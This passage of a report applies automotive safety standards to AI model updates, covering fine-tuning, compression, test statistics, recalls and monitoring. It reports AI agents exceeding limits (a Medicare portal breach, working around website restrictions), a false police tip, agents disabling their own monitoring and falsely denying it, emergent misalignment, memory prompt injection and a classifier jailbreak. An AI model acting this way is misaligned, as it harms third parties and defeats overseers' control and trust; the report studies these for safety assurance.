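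Both models are now old, and later results are more mixed. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small open models on five harmless datasets, using four training settings for each combination. They then tested the fine-tuned models on 1,840 unsafe requests. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the data and then declined. After the fifth pass, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was safer. Only the smallest, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, became less safe on average. A team that stopped training after the second pass could have reached the opposite conclusion about the same model and data.

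Medical fine-tuning is closer to the hospital example, and its effects also vary. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical texts. The fine-tuned version did worse on every safety measure. It gave biased judgements in 13 of 40 pairs of cases that differed in the patient's demographic details, while the original did so in 6. The sample is small, and two equally biased models would show a gap at least this wide about one time in nine. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that fine-tuning consistently improved safety in one family of medical models, UltraMedical, and reduced it in three others. The hospital company therefore cannot predict whether fine-tuning will improve or reduce safety, and has to measure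 the effect.

### Narrow training with broad effects

An update can also cause failures on tasks unrelated to the one it was meant to teach. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the requests presented the insecure code as educational.

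In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. For each kind, they generated 6,000 questions with correct and incorrect answers, fine-tuned GPT-4o on either the correct or the incorrect answers, and tested it on 44 prompts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on the correct answers did not become misaligned.

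An engineer who selected tests by subject would have repeated only the tests about cars and missed this. To find the cause, Wang and colleagues broke down the model's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and induced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening single features. The bad advice therefore seems to strengthen a general character that the model learned from its original training text.

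These experiments used deliberately bad training data, so they don't show that every fine-tuning run risks broad misalignment. With natural, human-written data, Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. A model they trained that learned to exploit flaws in real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, though it did become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), the effect was strong in a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters but not in two smaller ones, and it fell close to zero as the LoRA additions grew larger. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the effect as uneven across test questions, so a short list could miss it.

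The effect is also easy to reverse. About 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused in GPT-4o. An update can therefore make a failed test result outdated, just as it can a pass. Wang and colleagues suggest using internal features as an early warning, because the toxic persona feature sometimes indicated a problem before the model's sampled answers did. A developer could easily add this check to every update, but it would detect only the kinds of change that researchers have already linked to a feature.

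### Compression and the problem of noise

Compressing a model involves no new training task, and developers often check only whether the smaller copy still answers well. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this check on 51 combinations of model and numerical format. In nine of them, answer quality stayed within two percentage points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods that store each weight in 4 bits. Milder compression, to roughly five to eight bits per weight, changed refusals by less than 3 points.

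Some servers also compress the working memory that a model builds up during a conversation. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that in tests of eleven models, safety collapsed at anywhere from 6 bits to 2 bits, depending on the model, and that no single setting was safe for all of them.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, ran a more controlled experiment on three small models and registered the main tests in advance. Each 4-bit copy behaved differently:

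- Qwen2.5-3B became less safe in one setting. When the test supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, the copy continued into harmful content on 24.2% of prompts, against 18.0% for the original.
- Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious. It complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks.
- Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

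Random weight changes the same size as the rounding errors had almost no effect on average. The specific pattern of errors mattered, so a developer cannot infer safety from the number of bits and has to compare each copy with its original.

The same experiment shows why a team should not treat every changed result as a regression. Kaya also made 8-bit copies, which are nearly identical to the originals. An AI grader's verdicts changed on between 3% and 10% of the prompts, depending on the model, but the changes went both ways and the overall rates hardly moved. In conventional software, one newly failing test usually means somebody broke something, but a harmless model update could change 30 to 100 verdicts in a set of 1,000 safety prompts.

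A better test is to give both versions the same prompts and count the disagreements in each direction. Of the 400 jailbreak prompts, 54 succeeded only against the original Llama and 13 only against its 4-bit copy. If compression had made no difference, the split should have been roughly even. The team can run a nearly identical copy through the same test to see how much variation to expect from noise.

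### How many tests a claim needs

Comparing two versions can show that one is worse, but it does not show that either is safe enough. For that, a developer needs an upper limit on the failure rate. If a model fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent, the probability that it passes all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

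(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

To show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, the developer therefore needs about 300,000 tests without a failure. At 99% confidence, the figure rises to about 460,000. If some tests fail, the developer can use the exact binomial bound, which *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) applies to AI in clinical decisions:

| Failures found | 95% upper bound | Tests needed for 1 in 1,000 | Tests needed for 1 in 100,000 |
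|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4,700 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6,300 | 630,000 |

In the invented change record for the hospital summariser, the team found no wrong doses in 2,000 notes. This shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1 summary in 670 has a wrong dose. If the hospitals produce 10,000 summaries a day, up to about 15 of them could have a wrong dose. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take doctors 10,000 hours at two minutes per summary, and the next retraining would put that result in doubt.

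The formula also depends on three conditions that AI tests often fail to meet. The tests must be independent, so 300,000 variations on one template count for much less than 300,000 separate cases. Their inputs must resemble those the model will meet in use, which is impossible to guarantee when attackers search for new inputs. The grader must also catch every failure, and if it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes a way to include doubt about independence in the calculation, but an assessor still has to decide how much doubt is reasonable.

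Small regressions are hard to detect too. The drop from 89% to 87% between two of OpenAI's models in its Model Spec tests could easily be due to chance. If each score came from a separate random sample of 596 prompts, the standard error of the difference would be 1.9 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size, OpenAI would need about 4,100 prompts per version. Testing both versions on the same prompts can reduce the number needed.

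### The proven-in-use argument

A product in service gathers far more experience than a test programme can. ISO 26262 lets carmakers use that experience in a proven-in-use argument (Part 8, clause 14). If a component has already worked in the field, and its new use is sufficiently similar, its service record can replace some of the evidence that the standard would otherwise require. The carmaker must count observable incidents, which are failures reported from the field that could have violated a safety goal. The permitted rate depends on the ASIL:

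| ASIL | Incidents per hour must be below | Hours needed without an incident |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10 million | 12 million |
| B and C | 1 in 100 million | 120 million |
| D | 1 in 1 billion | 1.2 billion |

These figures use 70% confidence, so the earlier calculation now uses −ln(0.3), or about 1.2. Showing a rate below one in a billion hours therefore takes about 1.2 billion hours of operation, compared with 3 billion at 95% confidence. A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year would take three years to reach the ASIL D figure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the difficulty of demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is recognised even in IEC 61508, which recommends probabilistic testing.

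A popular AI model can build up experience much faster. With 100 million conversations a day (an invented figure), it would reach 1.2 billion in twelve days. But an incident counts only if somebody notices and reports it. A driver notices when a car brakes for no reason, whereas a patient may never learn that a summary left out an allergy. A clean record could therefore mean that the model is safe or that nobody is checking its answers. Users also bear the risk while the developer collects the evidence.

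An update weakens the record further. A carmaker that changes a component after collecting its service record must show that the change does not undermine the argument based on that record. It can do this after correcting a spelling mistake in a warning message, because engineers can see that the braking code is the same. A developer that retrains a model has no comparable way to show that the old experience still applies, and even retraining on the same data seldom reproduces the same weights. Under a strict reading of the standard, the developer would have to restart the count with each new set of weights.

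### Reusing the record of an older version

Restarting the count ignores that most updates are meant to improve a product and many do. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, developed a way to give the old record some weight. They use Bayesian inference, in which an assessor starts with a range of beliefs about the failure rate and updates them as test results arrive. A full analysis needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which few assessors can justify. Their conservative version needs only a few beliefs and calculates the worst result consistent with them.

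Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues calculate the highest expected failure rate that these beliefs allow for the new system:

| Tests passed by the new system, with no failures | Worst-case expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.513% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
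| 10,000 | 0.100% |

Before any tests, the method assumes the worst case that the assessor's doubts allow. The assessor sees a 10% chance that the new system is worse than the old one and a 1% chance that the old one was not as good as it seemed, so the worst case includes an 11% chance that the new system always fails. Ten passed tests make that very unlikely. After 1,000 tests, however, further successes hardly help, because a system that is no worse than the old one may be no better either, and the assessor has never claimed that the old one's failure rate was much lower than 1 in 1,000.

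Assessors can get below this floor if they believe that the old system may have no faults. If they give that a 50% probability and keep their other beliefs unchanged, 10,000 passed tests reduce the worst case to about 0.004%. That belief might be reasonable for a simple shutdown program in a nuclear plant, but not for a trained model, which Salay and colleagues advise engineers to assume will fail from time to time. The assessor of an AI model would instead need enough data on the old version to describe its probable failure rate in detail.

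Even then, the old record saves work only if the assessor is very confident that the updated system is no worse than the old one. In one example, an assessor who is certain of this needs 100,000 failure-free tests to support an expected failure rate of about 1 in 38,000, while the ordinary formula would require 175,000 at 99% confidence. An assessor who is only 90% certain needs 100,000 tests to support a rate of about 1 in 8,800, for which the ordinary formula would require about 40,000. The comparison is inexact because the two methods measure slightly different things.

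That belief can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the software. Littlewood and colleagues cite the Ariane 5 rocket, whose designers reused a guidance unit from Ariane 4. The designers wrongly believed that the new rocket would be no more demanding for the unit than the old one.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the method to a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. The share of difficult scenarios falls from 14% to 9%, and they use this drop to justify 90% confidence that summer driving is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones. The car's software stays the same, and they leave software updates to future work, so the ratio does not apply to a retrained model.

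AI developers would have to justify their confidence in each kind of update separately. In Kadadekar's study, at least nine of the 45 compressed versions were clearly worse at refusing harmful requests. On that evidence alone, an assessor could hardly be more than 80% confident that a new compressed model was no worse than the original. Comparing the two models on the same prompts could raise that figure, but only for the behaviour the prompts cover. The argument for confidence is stronger when a developer leaves the model unchanged and adds a filter to block dangerous answers. Littlewood and colleagues regard such extra safety checks as good grounds for confidence, apart from a small risk that the added check introduces a design fault.

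Operators can also use the method to guide a gradual rollout. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a proposal in which they deploy self-driving cars in stages and recalculate a conservative forecast of safe operation as experience accumulates. The early stages limit the harm if the initial confidence was misplaced.

### Training frameworks and AI graders as tools

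All of these calculations assume that the software used to produce and grade the model worked correctly. ISO 26262 covers such software in Part 8, clause 11, "Confidence in the use of software tools". The team assesses whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one, and how likely the team would be to notice. The answers determine a tool confidence level (TCL) from 1 to 3. A tool at TCL1 needs no further checks. The team must qualify a tool at TCL2 or TCL3, for example by testing it against known results or by showing that its makers developed it to a safety standard. The standard recommends stronger methods at higher ASILs.

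Engineers could apply the same scheme to the tools behind an AI model:

| Tool | Possible effect of a fault | How the team might notice | Plausible level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training framework | Faulty weights | Tests of the finished model | TCL2, or TCL3 if the tests are narrow |
| Compression software | A copy that behaves differently from the tested model | Comparison of every copy with its original | TCL1 if the comparison is thorough |
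| AI grader | Harmful answers that pass as safe | People reading a sample of the answers | TCL2, or TCL3 if nobody reads any |

A training framework is harder to check than a compiler because an engineer can compare a compiled program with its source code, but nobody knows in advance which weights a training run should produce. The team has to rely on tests of the finished model, which would expose a fault that ruined its answers but might miss one that affected only rare requests. A new version of the framework needs a new assessment, because qualification applies to a particular version and use.

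AI graders deserve the most attention because a lenient one can make every other result look better. Agreement between two graders gives some reassurance. Kadadekar had a second AI model relabel 11,470 answers, and it agreed with the first on 89.9%. Using the second model's labels did not change any of the study's findings about dangerous compressed models. But two graders can make the same mistakes, so agreement between them cannot replace a comparison with people.

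Kaya made that comparison for the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B. The AI grader's verdicts showed a rise of 6.2 percentage points in the share of harmful replies, while Kaya's own labels showed a rise of 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error. The results probably differed partly because the test cut off long replies. The grader tended to count a reply as harmful only once harmful content appeared, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to provide it. To save labour, Kaya labelled every pair of replies on which the grader had given the two versions different verdicts, plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample is essential because reviewing only the replies a grader has flagged can't reveal the ones it missed.

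An update to the tested model can also invalidate the grader's qualification. Some of the models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions began to answer safety prompts with a single letter. The grader, Llama Guard, marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe, presumably because they were unlike its training data. A team that had checked the grader only on the old model's answers would have taken these results as evidence that the update had made the model less safe.

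The grader may change as well, especially if the team rents it from another company. The team should record the grader's exact version and keep the old model's answers. If the grader has changed since the last release, the team can use the new version to re-grade the stored answers before comparing the two models' scores.

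## Monitoring, recall and change between releases

Even careful tests with qualified tools miss some faults, because a product is used in far more situations than any team can test. ISO 26262 therefore also applies after release, when the carmaker has to find and correct the remaining faults and eventually take the product out of service.

### What the standards require after release

ISO called the first edition of Part 7 "Production and operation". *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* (2018) adds service and decommissioning to the title and includes a separate clause on planning for all four. Decommissioning means taking a vehicle or part out of use for good. For automatic emergency braking (AEB), the carmaker might warn scrapyards that a radar sold for reuse needs to be aligned in its next car.

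In *Field Monitoring and the Continuous Pursuit of Functional Safety*, Wiedenhofer describes how a chip supplier handles parts that customers return. Engineers sort the failures by root cause, such as design, production, assembly or a gap in the tests, and record measures to prevent a repeat. They then check, usually on a test bench, whether an existing safety mechanism deals with the failure. If it does, the failure is not a safety anomaly. Otherwise, the supplier has to correct the product and update the risk analysis in its safety case.

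A developer could sort reports about a language model by the same rule. A dangerous answer would go into the statistics if the output filter blocked it and start an investigation if it reached a user. Engineers can examine a returned faulty chip, but they can investigate a bad answer only through the records the company kept. Without the conversation and the baseline that produced the answer, they have little to examine.

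Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the same period for AI components in vehicles. The examples below are invented, and the last column applies each subject to the hospital summariser from earlier sections:

| Subject in clause 14 | Neural network in the AEB camera | Hospital summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument | Check whether new lorry designs have made the training images outdated | Check whether doctors still read the original notes |
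| Technical measures and guidance against misuse | Switch AEB off when low sun blinds the camera | Hold back any summary without an allergy section |
| Field data collection | Store the images from just before each automatic braking | Store each summary, its baseline and the doctor's corrections |
| Field risk evaluation and countermeasures | Decide whether three reports of braking under sign gantries call for a new radar check | Decide whether omitted allergies justify withdrawing the release |
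| Retraining, re-validation, re-approval and redeployment | Approve the new network before it goes to the cars | Approve the new weights before hospitals use them |

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* notes that a team may need to adjust the AI safety requirements during operation as well as during development. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) write that when evidence contradicts a development assumption that led engineers to underestimate the risk, it must trigger a new evaluation and any necessary updates. In severe cases, they say, a good safety culture requires the company to be able to ground its fleet until it has dealt with the problem.

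Decommissioning appears at the end of the lifecycle diagram that Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld adapt from ISO/PAS 8800, but none of the headings in clause 14 mentions it. Decommissioning a hosted model would include revoking its access to other systems. A hospital that stops using the summariser should also cancel the summariser's permission to read patient records, and decide how long to keep the logs in case a patient later makes a claim.

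### Waymo's school bus recall

A recent recall shows how these steps work for software that a company can update remotely. Between August and November 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for a school bus, or began to, and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo gives most of the following dates in its filing with the US regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025):

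| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases software with a new method for predicting what other road users will do |
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet receives the release |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then passes it, and Waymo's field monitoring identifies the event |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to issue a fix outside the normal release schedule |
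| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected vehicles in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

The fault came from an interaction between old and new software. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. After the new prediction method was added, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as being in a bus's way and needing to move. An engineer who retested only the prediction software could have missed the fault, because the unsafe decision came from an unchanged feature.

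Waymo found the first event itself and later identified the cause while analysing a rise in such events. Outsiders noticed too. Police issued 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists media reports as the reason for its investigation. The last car was updated 56 days after the first known event. Waymo owned every affected vehicle, so it did not have to write to owners or wait for them to visit a workshop. The fault caused no collisions.

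The fix may not have been enough. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 9 November 2026 because most of the violations occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete. The school district in Austin, Texas, has documented 19 violations, including one in which a car drove on while a student was crossing the street. The NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, is examining an Austin incident from 12 January 2026 and others like it.

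NHTSA has not yet determined the cause of the later violations. Waymo's fix stopped the software from prioritizing clearing a bus's path over staying still. That supports a narrow claim about one cause, but the safety case needs the broader claim that the cars do not pass stopped school buses. The recall record is still useful because it gives the regulator a described fault and a completion date to compare with the later events.

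A company can also reduce risk before it has a fix. NHTSA records that when Waymo recalled software that could let its vehicles drive into standing water, it tightened weather limits and updated maps on all affected vehicles by 20 April 2026, while it was still developing the final remedy. NHTSA also records that Waymo restricted freeway driving as an interim measure in a recall over closed construction zones. An outside authority can also impose such limits. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's robotaxis from state freeways.

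### The agent incidents of 2026

AI companies also disclosed incidents in 2026, many involving agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. This record is useful, but calculating an incident rate also requires the total number of tasks. Nineteen cases in ten thousand tasks would be far more worrying than nineteen in ten million. The count also depends on how many tasks someone reviewed.

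In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay was between two and four months, but these dates do not show how much of it OpenAI spent discovering the breach and how much deciding whom to tell. Better monitoring would lead to earlier discovery, and a clear duty to report would shorten any delay after that.

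In the other well-known case, in July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam, which limited the harm, but marking a message as spam does not alert the developer whose model sent it, so detection depended on Anthropic. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

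The Waymo fault drew a federal investigation 25 days after the first known event, partly because other people could see it. A driverless taxi carries a number plate and its operator's name, and a bus driver knows at once when the taxi breaks the law, but a website owner may not be able to tell an AI agent from any other visitor. If every agent identified its operator in its requests, the people affected could report problems to the right company, although an agent that evades restrictions might also omit this information.

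Part 7 of ISO 26262 concentrates on the time from production onwards, but an AI agent can affect outsiders as soon as a test gives it internet access. Its developer therefore has to start field monitoring before the first such test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, much as Waymo kept its cars off freeways.

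Monitoring is also unreliable if the agent can change it. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Under ISO 26262's requirement for freedom from interference, a developer would have to show that an agent cannot edit its own logs or switch off the program that watches it, whatever instructions it receives. A system would fail that requirement if the agent had administrator rights on the computer that runs its monitor.

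### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer can correct a hosted model faster than Waymo corrected its cars. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about 24 hours, while Waymo took 12 days to install its fix. But a developer cannot force an update to weights that people have downloaded.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released the weights of a language model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew them about a day later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then, others had saved the files and uploaded copies elsewhere. A carmaker can find the owners of a recalled car through registration records, though some owners ignore the recall notice. The developer of an open-weight model usually has no list of who holds copies or which products contain them.

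The developer of a faulty model can delete its own copy, ask hosting sites to remove theirs, publish the hashes of the faulty files and release a corrected version. These steps reduce new downloads and help companies that want a safe model, but they do little to stop people who seek out the faulty version. If the fault is that the model gives instructions for making a weapon, these people may even learn from a public warning which version to look for.

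A developer cannot withdraw model weights after releasing them, which is a reason to demand more evidence before releasing weights than before launching a hosted service. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI reported evidence of this kind in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Before the company released the gpt-oss models, they fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It still performed worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold in both areas. The test examines the modified model an attacker might build as well as the one the developer intends to release, but it cannot cover training methods or tools that appear later.

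A developer could also offer the model as a hosted service for several months before publishing the weights, and would then find some faults while it could still correct them. The developer would learn little from the logs about the effects of fine-tuning, however, unless the service allowed customers to fine-tune the model.

### Changes without a release decision

A hazard's rating can rise even when the model's weights stay the same. Suppose the hospital's doctors check every summary against the original note in the first month, but most stop opening the notes after a year without a serious error. A doctor is then no longer likely to catch a wrong dose. The hazard would rise from ASIL B to ASIL D, as it did when the company added a tool that wrote prescriptions, but nobody would file a change request because the product hadn't changed.

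Stored memory can also change how a fixed model behaves. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations and saved facts, so two people using the same version may get different answers. In September 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a malicious web page could plant instructions in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app that made it send later conversations to a server he controlled. To investigate such an attack, a developer needs a dated history of what entered each user's memory and where it came from. Retrieved documents raise the same problem, except that a change to one document can affect every user at once.

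Learning in service goes further, because using the product changes the model's weights. Online recommendation systems have done this for years. In 2022, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, described one that can send newly learned parameters to its live servers within minutes. General-purpose assistants have mostly adapted to individual users by storing text rather than changing the weights.

A language model that comes close to learning in service is the one behind Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), the company explains that it puts a new version in front of users, records which suggestions they accept, trains on the results and repeats the process. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours, and Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. The company gives an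 example of a reward scheme: 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, minus 0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If a user accepts a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them 28% more often. These figures measure how useful the suggestions were to programmers, but programmers may also accept code with a security flaw. A safety record would need a separate measure of such flaws and a log of which version made each suggestion.

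Tab is trained on servers, and each version is a fixed set of weights, so a developer could in principle approve each one. Under the re-approval rule that Abbaspour and colleagues describe, one version every two hours would require twelve approvals a day, which only an automated process could manage. According to Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, however, many automotive organisations keep software ready for release at all times but still have a person approve each deployment.

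The standards provide little guidance on systems whose weights change without approval. Nolte and colleagues treat unsupervised learning at runtime as an additional category of safety challenges and note that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves online retraining to "other requirements". Similarly, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) finds that AMLAS, an established method for building safety arguments for machine learning, supports monitoring after deployment but does not fully address learning or adaptation at runtime.

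### Limits, checks and indicators

Cars have long contained software that adapts within limits. An engine controller learns from the exhaust sensor how much to correct the fuel supply and stores the correction for later journeys. Engineers can set a limit in advance because they know how the correction affects the fuel supply. If the correction exceeds that limit, the controller records a fault and turns on a warning lamp.

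A limit on how far a neural network's weights may move is a poor substitute, because Kaya's compression experiments showed that the size of a change does not determine its effect on safety. A developer has to limit what the system may learn or do instead. The hospital company could let the model remember a doctor's preferred format but not any medical fact. It could also reject any new weights that fail a fixed set of safety tests. The limit on what the model remembers is easier to defend because a program can enforce it.

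*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a runtime monitor that compares an AI component's behaviour with formal rules, puts the system into a safe state after a violation and logs the event for later improvements. Abbaspour and colleagues also guard against outdated information in their motorway example. If the car has received no valid map update for 24 hours, it must not use full autonomy until it gets one or checks its position against a suitable offline map. The hospital summariser could similarly be prevented from citing a dosing guideline that nobody had confirmed in the past month.

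Runtime checks on language models have better evidence behind them than most of the other substitutes. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested filters that examine both requests and answers. On 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. In a public challenge soon afterwards, however, a participant found a jailbreak that worked on all the test questions, so runtime checks need field monitoring too.

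Companies can use safety indicators, such as those UL 4600 requires, to spot problems before anyone is hurt. TRL's *Safety Monitoring Framework*, written for automated vehicles in Britain, uses both leading and lagging measures. A collision is a lagging measure, because the harm has already happened, while hard braking can be a leading one. For the summariser, a leading measure would be the share of summaries for which the doctor opens the original note. If the safety case assumes 90% and the share falls to 70%, the company has to act even if no patient has been harmed.

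Fraunhofer IKS's *Continuous Safety Assurance for AI-based Driving Functions* describes software that generates monitors from a formal version of the safety argument, so that every assumption about uncertainty has a corresponding measurement. This would make assumptions harder to forget, but the document describes a consulting service and includes no results. The Waymo recall offers more direct support for indicators, because a rise in a measured rate led engineers to the cause.

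Alarm thresholds are hard to set when failures are rare. Suppose one summary in 2,000 omits an allergy, and an edited guideline raises this to four in 2,000. Doctors who check 200 random summaries a day would expect to find one omission every ten days before the change and four afterwards. If the alarm is set at four omissions in ten days, the company has a 57% chance of detecting the change in any ten-day period and about a 2% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. At 10,000 summaries a day, about 200 would omit an allergy in those ten days, up from 50. Checking 1,000 summaries a day, with the alarm set at twelve omissions, raises the chance of detection to 98% and lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 0.5%, but gives the doctors five times as much work.

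An alarm is useful only if somebody has decided in advance how to respond. For a hosted model, the response will often be a rollback to the last approved baseline. As with GPT-4o, a rollback is quick only if the company has kept the old version ready to run. It cannot retract a tip that an agent has already sent to the police or remove data the agent has copied. If the agent's memory is rolled back too, restoring last week's copy deletes any legitimate information users have added since.

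The safety case can help a company choose between these responses. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe an incident team that learns of a new jailbreak on social media. The team could consult the safety case to see whether it covers this possibility and whether existing safeguards are enough. They add that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for these systems, so the team might not find an answer in it.

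Scheduled reviews cover changes too slow to set off an alarm. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for re-evaluating the assurance argument periodically and after incidents, but there is little direct evidence on how often to do this. The interval could depend on how fast the system and its use are changing. A summariser with fixed weights and no memory might need a review every six months, while a model that receives new weights every two hours would need automated checks on each version and a person to review the accumulated change at least weekly.

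## Who checks the record and what the law requires

The person who reviews a model's accumulated changes may report to the manager who wants to release the next version. Carmakers face the same conflict of interest. Part 2 of ISO 26262 addresses it with three kinds of check, called confirmation measures, and sets rules on how independent the checker must be.

### Reviews, audits and assessments

A confirmation review covers a single work product, such as the hazard analysis or the safety case. The reviewer decides whether the document gives convincing evidence that it contributes to functional safety. A functional safety audit covers the process, so the auditor looks for proof that the team carried out the activities in its safety plan. In a functional safety assessment, the assessor uses the results of the reviews and the audit to judge whether the item achieves functional safety, then recommends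 acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. After a rejection, the company must correct the problems and repeat the assessment.

In the AEB example, a reviewer of the hazard analysis might ask why the team chose E3 and not E4 for close following traffic. An auditor might pick ten changes to the braking threshold and ask to see the impact analysis for each. The assessor has to decide whether requiring both sensors to agree prevents braking without cause. A team could pass the audit and fail the assessment if it followed every procedure but chose a weak design.

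The standard defines four degrees of independence. For audits and assessments, the required degree rises with the ASIL:

| Degree | Who carries out the check | Audit and assessment |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | Someone other than the author, though the check itself is only recommended | ASIL B |
| I1 | Someone other than the author, and the check is compulsory | Not used |
| I2 | Someone outside the team who reports to a different direct superior | ASIL C |
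| I3 | Someone independent of the department in management, resources and authority over the release | ASIL D |

At ASIL A, the standard requires neither an audit nor an assessment. The review of the hazard analysis is an exception to this scale and needs I3 at every ASIL. The hazard analysis sets the ASIL, so a team that reviewed its own analysis could reduce all later scrutiny by underrating a hazard.

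Even under I3, a separate department of the same company can do the work if the project's managers do not control its budget or staff. Many carmakers and suppliers hire outside assessors anyway, partly because customers trust them more.

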